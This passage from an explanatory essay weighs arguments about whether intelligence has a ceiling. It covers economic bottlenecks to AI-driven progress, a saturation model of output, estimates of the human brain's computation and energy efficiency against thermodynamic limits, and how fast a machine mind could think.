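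But draws are not a reliable sign that a player is near the ceiling. Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana drew all 12 regular games of their 2018 world championship match, although programs were already far stronger than either of them. Stockfish also lost 1,358 of the 27,000 games, so it still makes mistakes, unless the testers started those games from positions that were already lost.

Chollet can accept this, because on his definition Stockfish has great skill and almost no intelligence. It gets its strength from built-in chess knowledge and enormous amounts of calculation. But people who worry about superintelligence, or hope for it, mostly care about what a machine can do. A limit on how efficiently a mind learns does not imply a low limit on its skill at tasks where practice is easy to get and calculation is fast.

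### Whether intelligence is a single quantity

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in 2017 that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but nobody would call it smarter overall. Kelly added that every known physical quantity is finite, so each dimension of intelligence must be finite too, and he asked what evidence there is that humans aren't already at the limit.

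There is plenty of evidence that the ceiling for memory, arithmetic and chess is well above the best humans. There may be no such evidence for other abilities, but a finite limit can still be very distant. The speed of light, for example, is finite but about 25 million times the speed of the fastest sprinter.

Kelly also argues that no mind can be the best at everything, because every design involves trade-offs. That may be true, but a machine doesn't have to match the best possible specialist in order to beat the best human one, and it can call on specialised programs when it needs them. (His separate complaint about "thinkism", the belief that thinking alone solves problems, concerns experiments more than the limits of the mind.)

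The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make the objection more precise in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. To put all minds on one scale, someone would have to list every type of task, decide how much each one counts, and combine the scores. One way of doing this might give a system an overall intelligence of 3.56, while an equally plausible one would give a very different number. They expect AI to remain "strange", sometimes showing superhuman insight and making surprising errors within the same field.

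If they are right, neither "this system is ten times as intelligent as a human" nor "human intelligence as a whole is close to its maximum" has a definite meaning. The objection therefore applies to Chollet's comparison of intelligence to a ball as much as to the tower comparison he rejects. A machine that did every task at least as well as the best human, and some of them far better, would still come out ahead however one weighted the tasks. Yudkowsky is happy to use a word other than "intelligence" for the gap that explains why humans have nuclear weapons and octopuses don't.

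### Speed, memory and copies

Chollet's bound applies only to how much skill a mind gets out of its information. In 2019 he listed efficiency in computation, time and energy as separate factors that a definition of intelligence could include. In his 2026 posts he grants that machines will have greater speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but says people can mostly get the same advantages from external tools.

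Towell replies that a notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner still has to think about them roughly seven at a time and will miss any pattern that involves all of them at once. His example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins from the combined influence of thousands of parts. Chollet could call AlphaFold one more external tool. In that case his ceiling applies to people working with powerful AI systems, and it may be very far above what people can do unaided.

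Tools don't increase the number of minds either. Barak sympathises with Chollet's essay, but thinks that a simulated population of average humans would speed up scientific discovery if it were larger and faster than the real one. Smith points out that companies can add artificial workers by building data centres, whereas the supply of human workers depends on the birth rate. Yudkowsky calls the general mistake "bounded, therefore harmless", and gives the example of a supernova, whose heat is finite but would still kill someone in a fireproof suit.

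Smith suggests that the distance to the ceiling varies by task. Humans may already be near the maximum at finding patterns in sparse data, forming judgements from them and putting them into words, but still far from it in mathematics, where an AI model recently disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. Smith writes that the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when discussing mathematics, but sounds like a fairly smart normal person when discussing where to have lunch. Smith quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think that many important real-world tasks are like choosing where to have lunch, because chance limits how well anyone can do.

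Chollet's 2019 paper supports a similar division. People find near-perfect short routes between a few points on a map, a task close to the navigation that human brains evolved for. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. Smith's claim about lunch has much less support. A system with a record of everything a person had eaten for ten years might recommend restaurants better than any friend could, but its advantage would come from more information rather than better reasoning.

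## The case that thinking is not what holds progress back

Even a mind far above the human level would have to wait for the results of its experiments. Kevin Kelly based an objection on this point in *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium. The essay's title refers to the belief that thinking alone solves problems. Kelly expects people to build a machine as smart as they are, and probably a smarter one, but he says "not much" would happen the day after it appeared.

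Kelly was replying to a scenario in which a new AI works out within hours how proteins fold, emails orders to a dozen laboratories, and two days later receives proteins that assemble themselves into a machine for building better machines. He thinks this confuses intelligence with work. Nobody could discover how cells age just by reading all the scientific literature and thinking about it. No AI could think over every past nuclear experiment and produce working fusion in a day. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Curing cancer takes experiments on living things, and these last days, months or years because thinking faster doesn't speed up a cell's metabolism.

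The collider is the strongest of these examples, because several theories can fit all the existing data equally well. The fusion example is weaker because it depends mostly on the words "in a day". An AI that took five years to design a good fusion reactor would still change the world. Part of the protein scenario has also come true with AlphaFold, although it learned to predict protein shapes by training on structures that laboratories had spent decades determining.

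Kelly has no doubt that a superhuman AI would speed up science, and he hopes the effect will be large. His argument is therefore good against instant discovery, but it implies little about what could happen in ten years. In a second post, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, he adds that solving problems also takes imagination and persistence, and that the most innovative ideas don't always come from the smartest people. These points support his case less, because a machine can repeat an experiment a thousand times without getting bored, and many people would count imagination as part of intelligence.

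### Amodei's bottlenecks and his estimate for biology

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, accepts nearly all of Kelly's obstacles and still expects very fast progress. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, he imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He then asks about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much a little more intelligence helps when everything else stays the same. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots does little good once it has run out of planes. Amodei lists five things that could play the part of the planes:

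- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments can't start until earlier ones have finished.
- Data may be missing, as in particle physics.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that nobody can predict them far ahead.
- Laws, habits and governments slow things down. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear held back nuclear power and supersonic flight, although both worked.
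- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

All but the last of these limits can ease with time. An AI might help build a bigger particle accelerator faster, or invent a test on cells that replaces a slow experiment on animals. Amodei expects the bottlenecks to be severe at first, and AI to find more ways around them over time. He thinks AI will probably help build better AI, but that the same bottlenecks will limit how much the extra intelligence achieves.

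His estimate for biology goes as follows:

1. Perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. Examples are genome sequencing and the gene-editing method CRISPR.
2. The supply of talent limits these discoveries more than the length of experiments does. A tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, and often years after they first became possible.
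3. So a large supply of brilliant researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.
4. Biology could then make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but he is very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one. These views are consistent if research has a fixed minimum delay, even though the first pace is at least as fast on average. If every new treatment needs four six-month rounds of experiments, each planned from the results of the one before, no treatment can be ready in under two years, however clever the researchers are. But with enough researchers and laboratories, a thousand treatments could go through the four rounds side by side and all be ready after two years.

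The second step is the least certain. The same people may keep making discoveries because early success brought them the best laboratories, much as a small lead can grow over a career in physics. CRISPR is also a mixed example. Biologists had known about the bacterial sequences since the 1980s, and Amodei counts another 25 years before anyone realised they could be used to edit genes. But researchers also spent those years finding out by experiment what the sequences did, so a cleverer biologist in 1990 could not have skipped all 25 years. The tenfold figure is an educated guess by Amodei, who has worked in biology and runs a company that sells AI, and he describes the essay's predictions as guesses.

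Amodei is more persuasive on clinical trials. Trials are long partly because most new drugs barely work, and detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many patients. A much better drug would therefore need a shorter trial. The mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 won approval in nine months, and Amodei thinks two would have been enough. Kelly's point about calendar time applies especially well to ageing, however. Amodei notes that scientists might double the human lifespan within the decade without yet knowing it, because the people they treated would still have to live that long.

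### Sosin on facts and the gaps between them

Amodei was writing about a future AI, but by 2026 some people thought that superintelligence had already arrived and wondered why so little had changed. One of them was Clifford Sosin, who calls the result "kind of incremental" in his essay *Maybe Intelligence Ain't All That*. In the passages that Noah Smith quotes on Noahpinion, Sosin explains that people have only sparse facts about the world and use reasoning to fill the gaps between them. A better reasoner fills the gaps faster and more accurately but produces no new facts.

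How far reasoning can go beyond what is already known depends on the subject. It can go a long way in coding, mathematics and most administrative work, where the rules are consistent and answers are fairly easy to check. In biology, materials, economies and ecosystems, many parts interact, and a plausible guess about the gap between two facts is often wrong, so someone has to run the experiment or build the prototype. Sébastien quotes Sosin's reason in *The limit of intelligence is contact with reality*: "the smallest object that can perfectly simulate the universe is the universe itself." Sosin still expects AI to matter about as much as the industrial revolution did, but not overnight.

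The division fits AI's record so far quite well, since AI has advanced fastest in mathematics and programming. The remark about simulating the universe is a weaker argument than it seems, because hardly anyone needs a perfect simulation. Engineers design bridges without tracking every atom in the steel. A model only has to be good enough for the job, and how often a rough one will do varies a great deal within biology and within economics.

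Smith also thinks Sosin's division may leave out a large middle ground. Linguists spent decades looking for simple laws of human communication and made little progress, but language models learned to produce fluent text anyway. Smith calls such patterns "cloud laws": regularities that are too diffuse for a person to grasp or explain but that a machine can find and use. He suggests that turbulence, plasma and parts of economics may work this way. If so, a lot of what looks like missing facts could already be sitting in existing records. Language is his one clear example, though, and it is an unusually favourable one, because people had already written down an enormous amount of it. There is no comparable archive of fusion plasmas. (Whether reasoning can add information at all, in the mathematical sense, is a separate matter.)

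### A model in which intelligence saturates

The neuroscientist Konrad Körding and the economist Ioana Marinescu model the bottleneck argument mathematically in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025). They illustrate it with baseball in *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*. A batter's brain does impressive calculations, and more intelligence keeps helping, but by less and less. Even an infinitely smart batter would miss balls that are out of reach or too fast for a human arm.

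Their model divides the economy into two sectors. The intelligence sector covers everything people can do remotely. The physical sector covers everything that requires a body on the spot, including some highly intellectual work, such as surgery, teaching in a classroom and arguing a case in court. Write K for the output of the physical sector, L for the output of the intelligence sector and Y for the output of the whole economy. In slightly simplified notation, the physical sector combines machines M and workers W:

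K = [a × M^r + (1 − a) × W^r]^(1/r)

The intelligence sector combines AI, written A, with human thinkers H:

L = [b^(1−s) × A^s + (1 − b)^(1−s) × H^s]^(θ/s)

Here a is the weight on machines, b is the share of thinking tasks that AI has taken over, and r and s determine how easily machines can replace people in each sector. A stands for effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. The exponent θ allows for diminishing returns to scale, and Körding and Marinescu set it at 0.94. Once AI does all the thinking, b equals 1 and the second equation shrinks to L = A^0.94, so doubling the AI raises L by about 92 percent. Thinking itself therefore hardly saturates in their main case. The saturation comes from the last equation, which combines the two sectors:

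Y = [τ × K^ρ + (1 − τ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight τ measures the importance of physical work. The exponent ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily thinking can replace physical work. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, and the physical term alone sets the limit.

A simple case makes this easier to see. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

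Y = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L).

When K = L = 1, output is also 1. Doubling the thinking raises output to 1.33, ten times as much raises it to 1.82, and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98. Even unlimited thinking only removes the second term, which leaves 1/0.5 = 2, so with physical capacity fixed, no amount of intelligence can more than double output.

The result changes completely with the elasticity. This table keeps the equal weights and the fixed physical capacity, and shows how many times output grows:

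| Elasticity | 100 times the thinking | 1 million times the thinking | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 1.33 | 19 | about 71,000 | no limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between thinking and physical work is above 1, thinking can replace physical work well enough that output grows without limit, even if physical capacity never changes. Körding and Marinescu find no saturation in a case with an elasticity of 1.33. They regard values below 1 as more realistic, and use 0.6 as their main value while also trying values from 0.5 to 0.9.

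But nobody has measured this elasticity directly. Körding and Marinescu borrow the 0.6 from estimates of how easily machines and workers replace each other in American manufacturing, because they think machines resemble the physical input and workers resemble the thinking input. The weights are uncertain too. Their main case gives physical work a weight of 0.20 rather than 0.5, a value they chose for illustration, and unlimited thinking would then multiply output by about 11. With the same weight and an elasticity of 0.9, it would multiply output by nearly two million. Output is "saturating" in all these cases, meaning that it has a limit, but even an elevenfold rise would be larger than most economists forecast from AI.

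The two authors also offer evidence that returns to intelligence diminish. Computers and communications technology added at most about one percentage point to annual economic growth at their peak, in the 1990s and 2000s, even though computing power was doubling about every two years. In a 2024 survey of American adults, time savings from generative AI averaged 1.4 percent across everyone, including those who didn't use it. Two boys who later won Nobel Prizes were tested for Lewis Terman's long study of gifted children, begun in the 1920s, and rejected because their IQs were too low.

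None of this shows that physical capacity is the cause. Companies often take years to reorganise around a new technology, which would produce the same slow growth. The chatbots of 2024 were also far weaker than today's systems. Terman's rejected boys show that an IQ test can miss talent, but the study of mathematically gifted children described earlier supports the opposite conclusion. Körding and Marinescu reasonably claim only that the evidence is consistent with saturation, but it is also consistent with several other explanations.

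Their model is most useful for locating the disagreement. Someone who expects explosive growth from intelligence alone has to believe that thinking can replace physical work fairly easily, or will come to do so. There are precedents for this. A video call can replace a flight, and a good computer model can replace a wind-tunnel test. Better thinking can't reduce the steel a factory needs this month, but over ten years its owners can redesign the product to use less. Amodei's claim that intelligence finds ways around its bottlenecks implies that the elasticity of substitution between the two rises with time.

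### What a better thinker could do about the bottlenecks

Kelly's argument assumes that the existing data is nearly exhausted, and the saturation result assumes that physical capacity is fixed. A better thinker might change both. *Think Twice* (2013), a detailed reply to Kelly, starts with discoveries that came long after the materials for them were available. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight with passengers was in 1783. Around 100 BC, Greek craftsmen built the Antikythera mechanism, a bronze device with about 30 gears that showed the positions of the Sun, Moon and planets. Nobody is known to have built anything as complex for another 1,400 years.

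Balloons are the better example, because no missing fact or tool explains the delay in inventing them. They suggest that some useful inventions nobody has thought of are probably within reach today. This example doesn't show how many there are, or whether a cure for cancer is one of them.

*Think Twice* also argues that a good enough mind needs surprisingly little data. In one study, half the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of only 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits. However, they already knew what Napoleon looked like, and picking one face out of a million familiar ones takes only about 20 bits, so 168 is plenty. The example shows that a mind that already knows a lot can infer a lot from a few observations, which is much more encouraging for subjects with a large literature than for new ones.

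Some knowledge has never been written down. Smith gives the example of the German company Zeiss, which makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its largest bump would be a millimetre high. Nobody at Zeiss could explain the whole method, because it consists of many small tricks spread among its employees. Smith suggests that firms could record their workers with sensors and smart glasses, and that AI could combine the recordings and propose improvements. This would get more out of existing factories, but it would take more than reasoning, because the sensors supply new observations and someone still has to try each improvement on real equipment.

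Choosing experiments well can greatly reduce how many are needed, but running more of them at once can save more time. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium, and a laboratory can mix compounds together without spoiling the test. Trying them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. A cleverer researcher could find the right compound in ten tests by mixing half of them, seeing whether the mixture works, and repeatedly halving the group that contains it. But each of these tests depends on the result of the one before. If a test takes a week, this method takes ten weeks, while a laboratory with enough equipment to run all 1,000 tests at once would finish in one.

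Equipment of this kind already exists. *Think Twice* describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each, and discusses the possibility of warehouses full of them. Its other historical example, the Second World War, also depends on equipment. Between 1939 and 1945, governments produced jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and early general-purpose computers, and the paper offers a guess that innovation ran three or four times as fast as before the war. Governments had brilliant scientists, but also huge budgets and new factories, so the war is evidence for increasing thinking and physical capacity together.

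Simulation could replace some experiments. Kelly anticipated this reply and objected that people would have to check any simulation of a cell against real cells, which live at their own pace. He is right about the first check, but researchers can then use a reliable simulation millions of times without repeating the check, as engineers do when they calculate whether a new bridge will stand. Simulation saves the least time where the check is slow. A model of how a drug affects people over 40 years is hard to trust until somebody has observed people for much of that time, or has found an early sign in the blood that reliably predicts the outcome. Amodei thinks such a sign may be the most important thing that research on ageing lacks.

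The strongest objection to the saturation argument is that intelligent machines could build more physical capacity. A reader commenting on Körding and Marinescu's article argued that AI could design robots and the factories that make them, and so quickly gain a large influence on the physical world. Smith similarly notes that a society can keep adding robots by reinvesting part of its output. Körding and Marinescu reply that robот prices have fallen much more slowly than AI prices. Adjusted for inflation, the average industrial robot cost more than $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 in 2025, whereas the price of a given AI task has recently halved about every six months. If robots did take over most physical work, the two sectors would become tasks that machines can do and tasks that still need humans, and the human tasks would then be the bottleneck.

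That answer works only as long as important tasks remain that machines can't do. It also makes the speed of building the central issue. In the simple case above, with an elasticity of 0.5 and unlimited thinking, output is always twice physical capacity, so the two grow at the same rate. Physical and other capital in the United States grew by 3.4 percent a year between 1987 and 2024, fast enough to double in about 21 years. If machines could design and build enough new factories, laboratories and robots to double physical capacity every two years, output would double just as often, even though thinking alone could still never do more than double it.

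## How close the human brain is to physical limits

The brain makes up about 2 percent of a person's weight but uses about 20 percent of the body's energy, or roughly 20 watts, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025). Hard mental work adds only about 5 percent, or roughly one watt, to what the brain uses at rest. If those 20 watts already yield nearly as much computation as physics allows, a machine could out-think a person only by using more power or by computing more cleverly. If the brain wastes most of its energy, a machine could match it on far less power. Estimates of the waste range from a factor of ten to more than a hundred million, mainly because people compare the brain with different limits.

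### What the brain does with 20 watts

The philosopher Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and tried four ways of estimating how many FLOP/s would be enough to do everything a brain can do. The method he trusts most counts signals. A neuron fires by sending an electrical pulse, called a spike, down its axon, a long fibre that branches and meets other neurons at junctions called synapses. A summary of the work, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), gives the steps:

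1. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses.
2. An average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses each second.
3. Reproducing the effect of one signal takes somewhere between 1 and 100 FLOPs.
4. So 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s should be enough, and learning probably fits within the same range.

His other methods give a wider spread:

| Method | Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s |
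|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals crossing synapses | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional (visual cortex) | Programs that classify images, scaled up | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Functional (retina) | Models of the retina, scaled up | 10^12 to 10^20 |
| Limit | The Landauer limit at 20 watts | at most 10^19 to 10^21 |
| Communication | How fast the brain moves information | 10^14 or less, up to 3 × 10^17 |

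Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain, and gives less than a 10 percent chance that a machine would need more than 10^21. The limit method gives a firm maximum only if the brain does something like ordinary FLOPs, and physics doesn't guarantee that it does. All these figures also estimate how much computation would be enough, and the minimum could be lower.

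The brain uses very little of its energy for computation in the narrow sense. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, distinguish computation, which combines a neuron's inputs, from communication, which carries signals between neurons. The preprint, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, estimates that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, uses 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication. Eliminating the energy used for computation would therefore save only about 3 percent of the combined 3.6 watts, since communication uses the other 97 percent. Most of the rest of the brain's 20 watts escapes as heat when cells turn glucose into usable fuel, or goes to cell maintenance and to other parts of the brain.

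### A gap of about six orders of magnitude

If the brain performs 10^15 operations a second on 20 watts, it uses 2 × 10^-14 joules per operation. The Landauer limit at body temperature is about 3 × 10^-21 joules for each bit erased. If an operation has to erase ten bits, it needs at least 3 × 10^-20 joules, and the brain uses nearly 700,000 times as much. This gap is about six orders of magnitude, the same figure Yudkowsky gave in 2021.

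Measurements of synapses' energy use give a similar number. A synapse in the primate cortex uses about 200,000 molecules of ATP, the fuel of living cells, every second, according to *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012). One molecule releases about 10^-19 joules, so a synapse uses about 2 × 10^-14 joules a second. If one signal crosses it each second, each signal uses about 2 × 10^-14 joules. The agreement supports the estimate of energy use, but both calculations depend on the guess that a synapse carries roughly one signal a second.

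The gap depends heavily on the assumed FLOP/s and number of erasures. Across Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, it falls from about 70 million to about 7,000. Carlsmith also cites an estimate that the most efficient current design for multiplying two 8-bit numbers erases 512 bits. With 512 erasures instead of ten, the gap at 10^15 FLOP/s shrinks to about 13,000. With 512 erasures and 10^17 FLOP/s, the gap is a factor of 130.

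Most of the experts who discussed the matter with Carlsmith still expect the brain to be far from the limit. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert points out that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to move a single bit along an axon. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel says the nerves that carry the signal to kick a leg use far more energy than the information in the signal requires, partly because such a large system needs redundancy. A typical spike in the cortex releases 10^10 to 10^11 times kT, the unit of thermal energy used to define the Landauer limit. Since one spike reaches thousands of synapses, that is still millions of kT per synapse.

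Evolution has produced processes much more efficient than spikes. Carlsmith cites research that puts ribosomes, the molecular machines that assemble proteins, only about one order of magnitude above the Landauer limit. This makes it harder to attribute the inefficiency of spikes to living tissue in general.

*Neural Computation at the Thermal Limit* (Levy, Berger and Fleidervish, 2014) tries to close the gap by redefining computation. It begins with the energy needed to raise a neuron's voltage by 16 thousandths of a volt, enough to make it fire, which is about 2.7 × 10^-13 joules. If a spike carries 6 bits, each bit uses more than ten million times the Landauer limit, and allowing for leakage and inhibitory signals raises the figure to over a billion. The paper then counts only the final step as computation, in which the accumulated voltage opens the channels that set off the spike, and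 classes 99.998 percent of the energy as communication. That final step may run close to the limit, but a neuron cannot fire without the other steps. Even if the hypothesis is right, it describes the efficiency of one molecular event rather than of thinking. Levy's later work with Calvert estimates that a neuron's computation uses 10^8 times the theoretical minimum energy, even with most communication left out.

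### Cannell's argument that the real gap is small

Cannell thinks all these comparisons use the wrong limit. In *Brain Efficiency*, he compares the brain with the best machine engineers could build from conventional parts, which turn the energy of each signal into heat. He estimates that the brain's efficiency is within about one order of magnitude of that machine's. If he is right, AI hardware will have used up most of its possible efficiency gains by the time it matches the brain, so an AI could not then make itself vastly more capable just by designing better chips of the same kind. His argument has three steps, and each met a serious objection.

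**A reliable bit takes more energy than the Landauer limit.** The limit at room temperature is about 0.02 electronvolts (one electronvolt is about 1.6 × 10^-19 joules). Random thermal motion can flip a bit if the energy barrier between its two states is too low. Cannell puts the error rate at 49 percent for a barrier of 0.02 electronvolts, which makes the bit useless, and at 1 percent for a barrier of 0.1. At 1 electronvolt, about 50 times the Landauer limit, errors are so rare that a computer with billions of parts can work.

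A pseudonymous writer, DaemonicSigil, replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that a high barrier doesn't have to waste energy. Lifting a ball over a hill takes work, and a higher hill makes the ball less likely to roll back by accident. But lowering the ball on the far side can in principle return that work. Only the Landauer minimum has to become heat, however reliable the bit is. DaemonicSigil found this point in one of the papers Cannell had cited for the higher figure.

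Cannell answered that conventional computers recover none of this energy, and that the passage was about hypothetical reversible machines. Replying to DaemonicSigil's longer post, *Time and energy costs to erase a bit*, he also objected that the calculation averaged over many erasures, while a logic circuit has to erase each bit correctly.

Physics supports part of each position. *Refining Landauer's Stack* (2020), by Boyd, Riechers, Crutchfield and colleagues, examines devices whose controls follow a sequence that looks the same run backwards, like a pulse that rises and falls symmetrically. Reliable erasure in these devices takes far more energy than the Landauer limit, and the energy needed grows without bound as the error rate approaches zero. The paper recommends developing controls without this symmetry. Cannell's extra energy requirement therefore holds for an important class of machines,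 but it is not a general law.

**Synapses are analog, and analog precision takes a lot of energy.** Cannell treats the arrival of a signal at a synapse as roughly one multiplication, carried out by a flow of charged particles instead of by digital logic. Random variation in the flow limits its precision. The average variation in a count of N particles is about the square root of N, so telling 256 levels apart (8 bits) takes about 256 × 256 particles, or 65,000. Cannell rounds this up to 100,000 and notes that about that many ions cross the membrane when a typical synapse transmits. DaemonicSigil estimates that this takes about 6,000 electronvolts per multiplication, which comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt over the whole brain.

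Each extra bit of precision quadruples the number of particles. Direct estimates for synapses in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, average around 5 bits, which would make the minimum 64 times lower than at 8 bits. Cannell replies that synapses vary in precision and that the most precise ones account for most of the energy.

DaemonicSigil mainly objects that physics doesn't require the multiplication to be analog. A digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers has to erase at most the 16 bits of input, which takes less than 0.32 electronvolts, almost 20,000 times less than the analog figure. Cannell calls this nonsense because it ignores how a working multiplier is built and wired.

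Figures in Carlsmith's report show where most of the difference comes from. The efficient multiplier that erases 512 bits would need about 10 electronvolts if each erasure took only the Landauer minimum. One estimate puts a digital 8-bit multiplier at about 3,000 transistors, compared with four to eight for an analog one. At 1 electronvolt per transistor, the digital multiplier needs 3,000 electronvolts before counting the wires, close to what the analog version needs. Cannell's second step is therefore reasonable if his first one holds. But if machines can recover the energy of their bits, they can avoid most of this energy use.

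**Wires lose energy along their whole length.** Cannell models a wire as a row of tiles, each about one nanometre long. In the discussion thread *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, he describes each tile as a tiny computer that passes its input along unchanged. If every tile turns 1 electronvolt into heat for each bit that passes, a millimetre of wire loses about 100 femtojoules per bit (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules). Lower voltages and heavy error correction could reduce that to about 10. The wires on real chips lose between 10 and 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, which Cannell takes as support for his model. He calculates that the brain's wiring needs a minimum of 0.1 to 1 watt.

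Together, the wires and synapses need a minimum of roughly 0.2 to 2 watts, compared with Cannell's figure of 10 watts for the whole brain. The brain would then be 5 to 50 times less efficient than the best conventional machine of the same layout.

### The dispute over wires

The physicist Steven Byrnes rejected the tile model altogether in an argument reprinted in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*. Suppose the voltage at one end of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long rises smoothly over a tenth of a billionth of a second. The signal travels so fast that the voltage rises along the whole wire at practically the same time. The wire never holds a row of separate bits to be erased one after another, so the Landauer limit doesn't apply to each tile. Real wires do lose energy, but standard electronics already explains the loss from their resistance, capacitance and inductance.

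DaemonicSigil made the point more simply. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and whoever stops it can in principle recover the energy that set it moving.

Another participant, spxtr, looked for an ordinary product that uses less energy than Cannell's minimum, and chose 100 metres of coaxial cable, the kind that connects radio antennas. If a sender puts in 1 watt at 5 gigahertz, less than a tenth of it reaches the other end. But the noise is so weak that the surviving signal could carry about 160 billion bits a second. The loss is about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, about 1/200 of Cannell's supposed minimum of 10.

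One working cable is enough to refute a universal minimum. The example is a weaker guide to chips, because such a cable is far too thick to fit on one, and thin wires have much higher resistance. It also assumes that the receiver extracts every bit that information theory allows. spxtr concluded that chips lose as much energy as they do because of many engineering constraints, not a theoretical minimum. The same is probably true of axons, which don't carry signals as metal wires do. An axon renews the pulse along its length by letting ions flow through its membrane, and the cell then has to pump them back.

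The contest's organiser awarded $150 each to Byrnes, DaemonicSigil and Ege Erdil. The organiser had once given a talk presenting Cannell's view, but the debate made him much more sceptical of it, and he now thinks the tile model is probably invalid. He describes himself as a layman, so his verdict is weaker evidence than the cable. He still thinks many of Cannell's points about the trade-offs in designing brains and computers are sensible.

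Cannell kept his argument but narrowed it. He said he had always meant conventional computers that don't recover their energy, and agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation" more consistently. He accepts that reversible or other exotic machines could eventually be more efficient, but doubts that reversible computers will be practical soon.

The brain probably uses several orders of magnitude more energy than thermodynamics requires, and six is a reasonable central guess. The gap between the brain and the best possible conventional machine may be only one or two orders of magnitude, although Cannell's calculation of it now depends partly on a wire model that has failed. His comparison with real chips has held up better. The V100, the AI chip that Carlsmith used as his example in 2020, uses about 3 × 10^-12 joules per FLOP, or 150 times the brain's energy per operation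 if the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, call brains by far the most energy-efficient computing devices known. But they add that the brain's exact efficiency may remain unknown until researchers find a biological equivalent of the FLOP.

### How fast a mind could think

Yudkowsky and Soares stress speed more than any other advantage. Their figure of 10,000 times human speed comes from a calculation in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while by their account even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, a ratio of at least ten million. They then suppose that imitating one spike takes 1,000 sequential transistor steps, which reduces the ratio to 10,000. At that speed, a mind would do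 a year of human thinking in about 53 minutes.

They think 1,000 steps is generous and don't present the figure as a forecast. Cannell puts the top firing rate at about 1,000 spikes a second instead of 100, which would cut the result to 1,000-fold. Either way, the calculation covers only how fast the parts can switch, not what it takes to supply them with data.

Cannell's reply concerns that energy use. An artificial neural network stores what it has learned as connection strengths, and a network the size of the brain might need 10^15 bits to hold them. Ordinary computers keep these strengths in separate memory, a few centimetres from the processor. Cannell estimates that reading them all once would take almost 3,000 joules, so reading them 100 times a second would take about 300 kilowatts. In a brain, each synapse stores its strength and multiplies incoming signals by it, so only the signals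 have to travel.

*Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* gives figures that support him on the energy needed to move data. Adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules, but fetching them from memory can take about 64,000 times as much.

Cannell therefore expects machines to gain more in numbers than in speed. By his estimate, a single 2021 graphics chip had enough computing power to run a brain-sized network at the brain's speed, but less than a thousandth of the memory needed. It would take about 1,000 such chips to hold the network, and together they would have enough computing power to run 1,000 copies at that speed. For a problem whose steps must be done in order, a thousand minds at human speed are less useful than one mind running a thousand times faster.

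This is a strong objection to assuming that chips like today's can turn their clock rate directly into speed of thought, but it is much weaker as a limit on machines in general. Cannell calculates that a brain-like computer, with its memory and processing in the same place, would use about 10 watts at the brain's speed, and that its power use would rise in proportion to its speed. A mind 10,000 times as fast would then need 100 kilowatts, roughly the power of ten data-centre racks, and one a million times as fast would need 10 megawatts. Cannell warns that 10 megawatts of heat would make a brain-sized object hotter than the surface of the Sun, but his formula assumes that the heat leaves only by radiation. A data centre can spread its equipment out and cool it with liquid, although the longer wires would delay signals.

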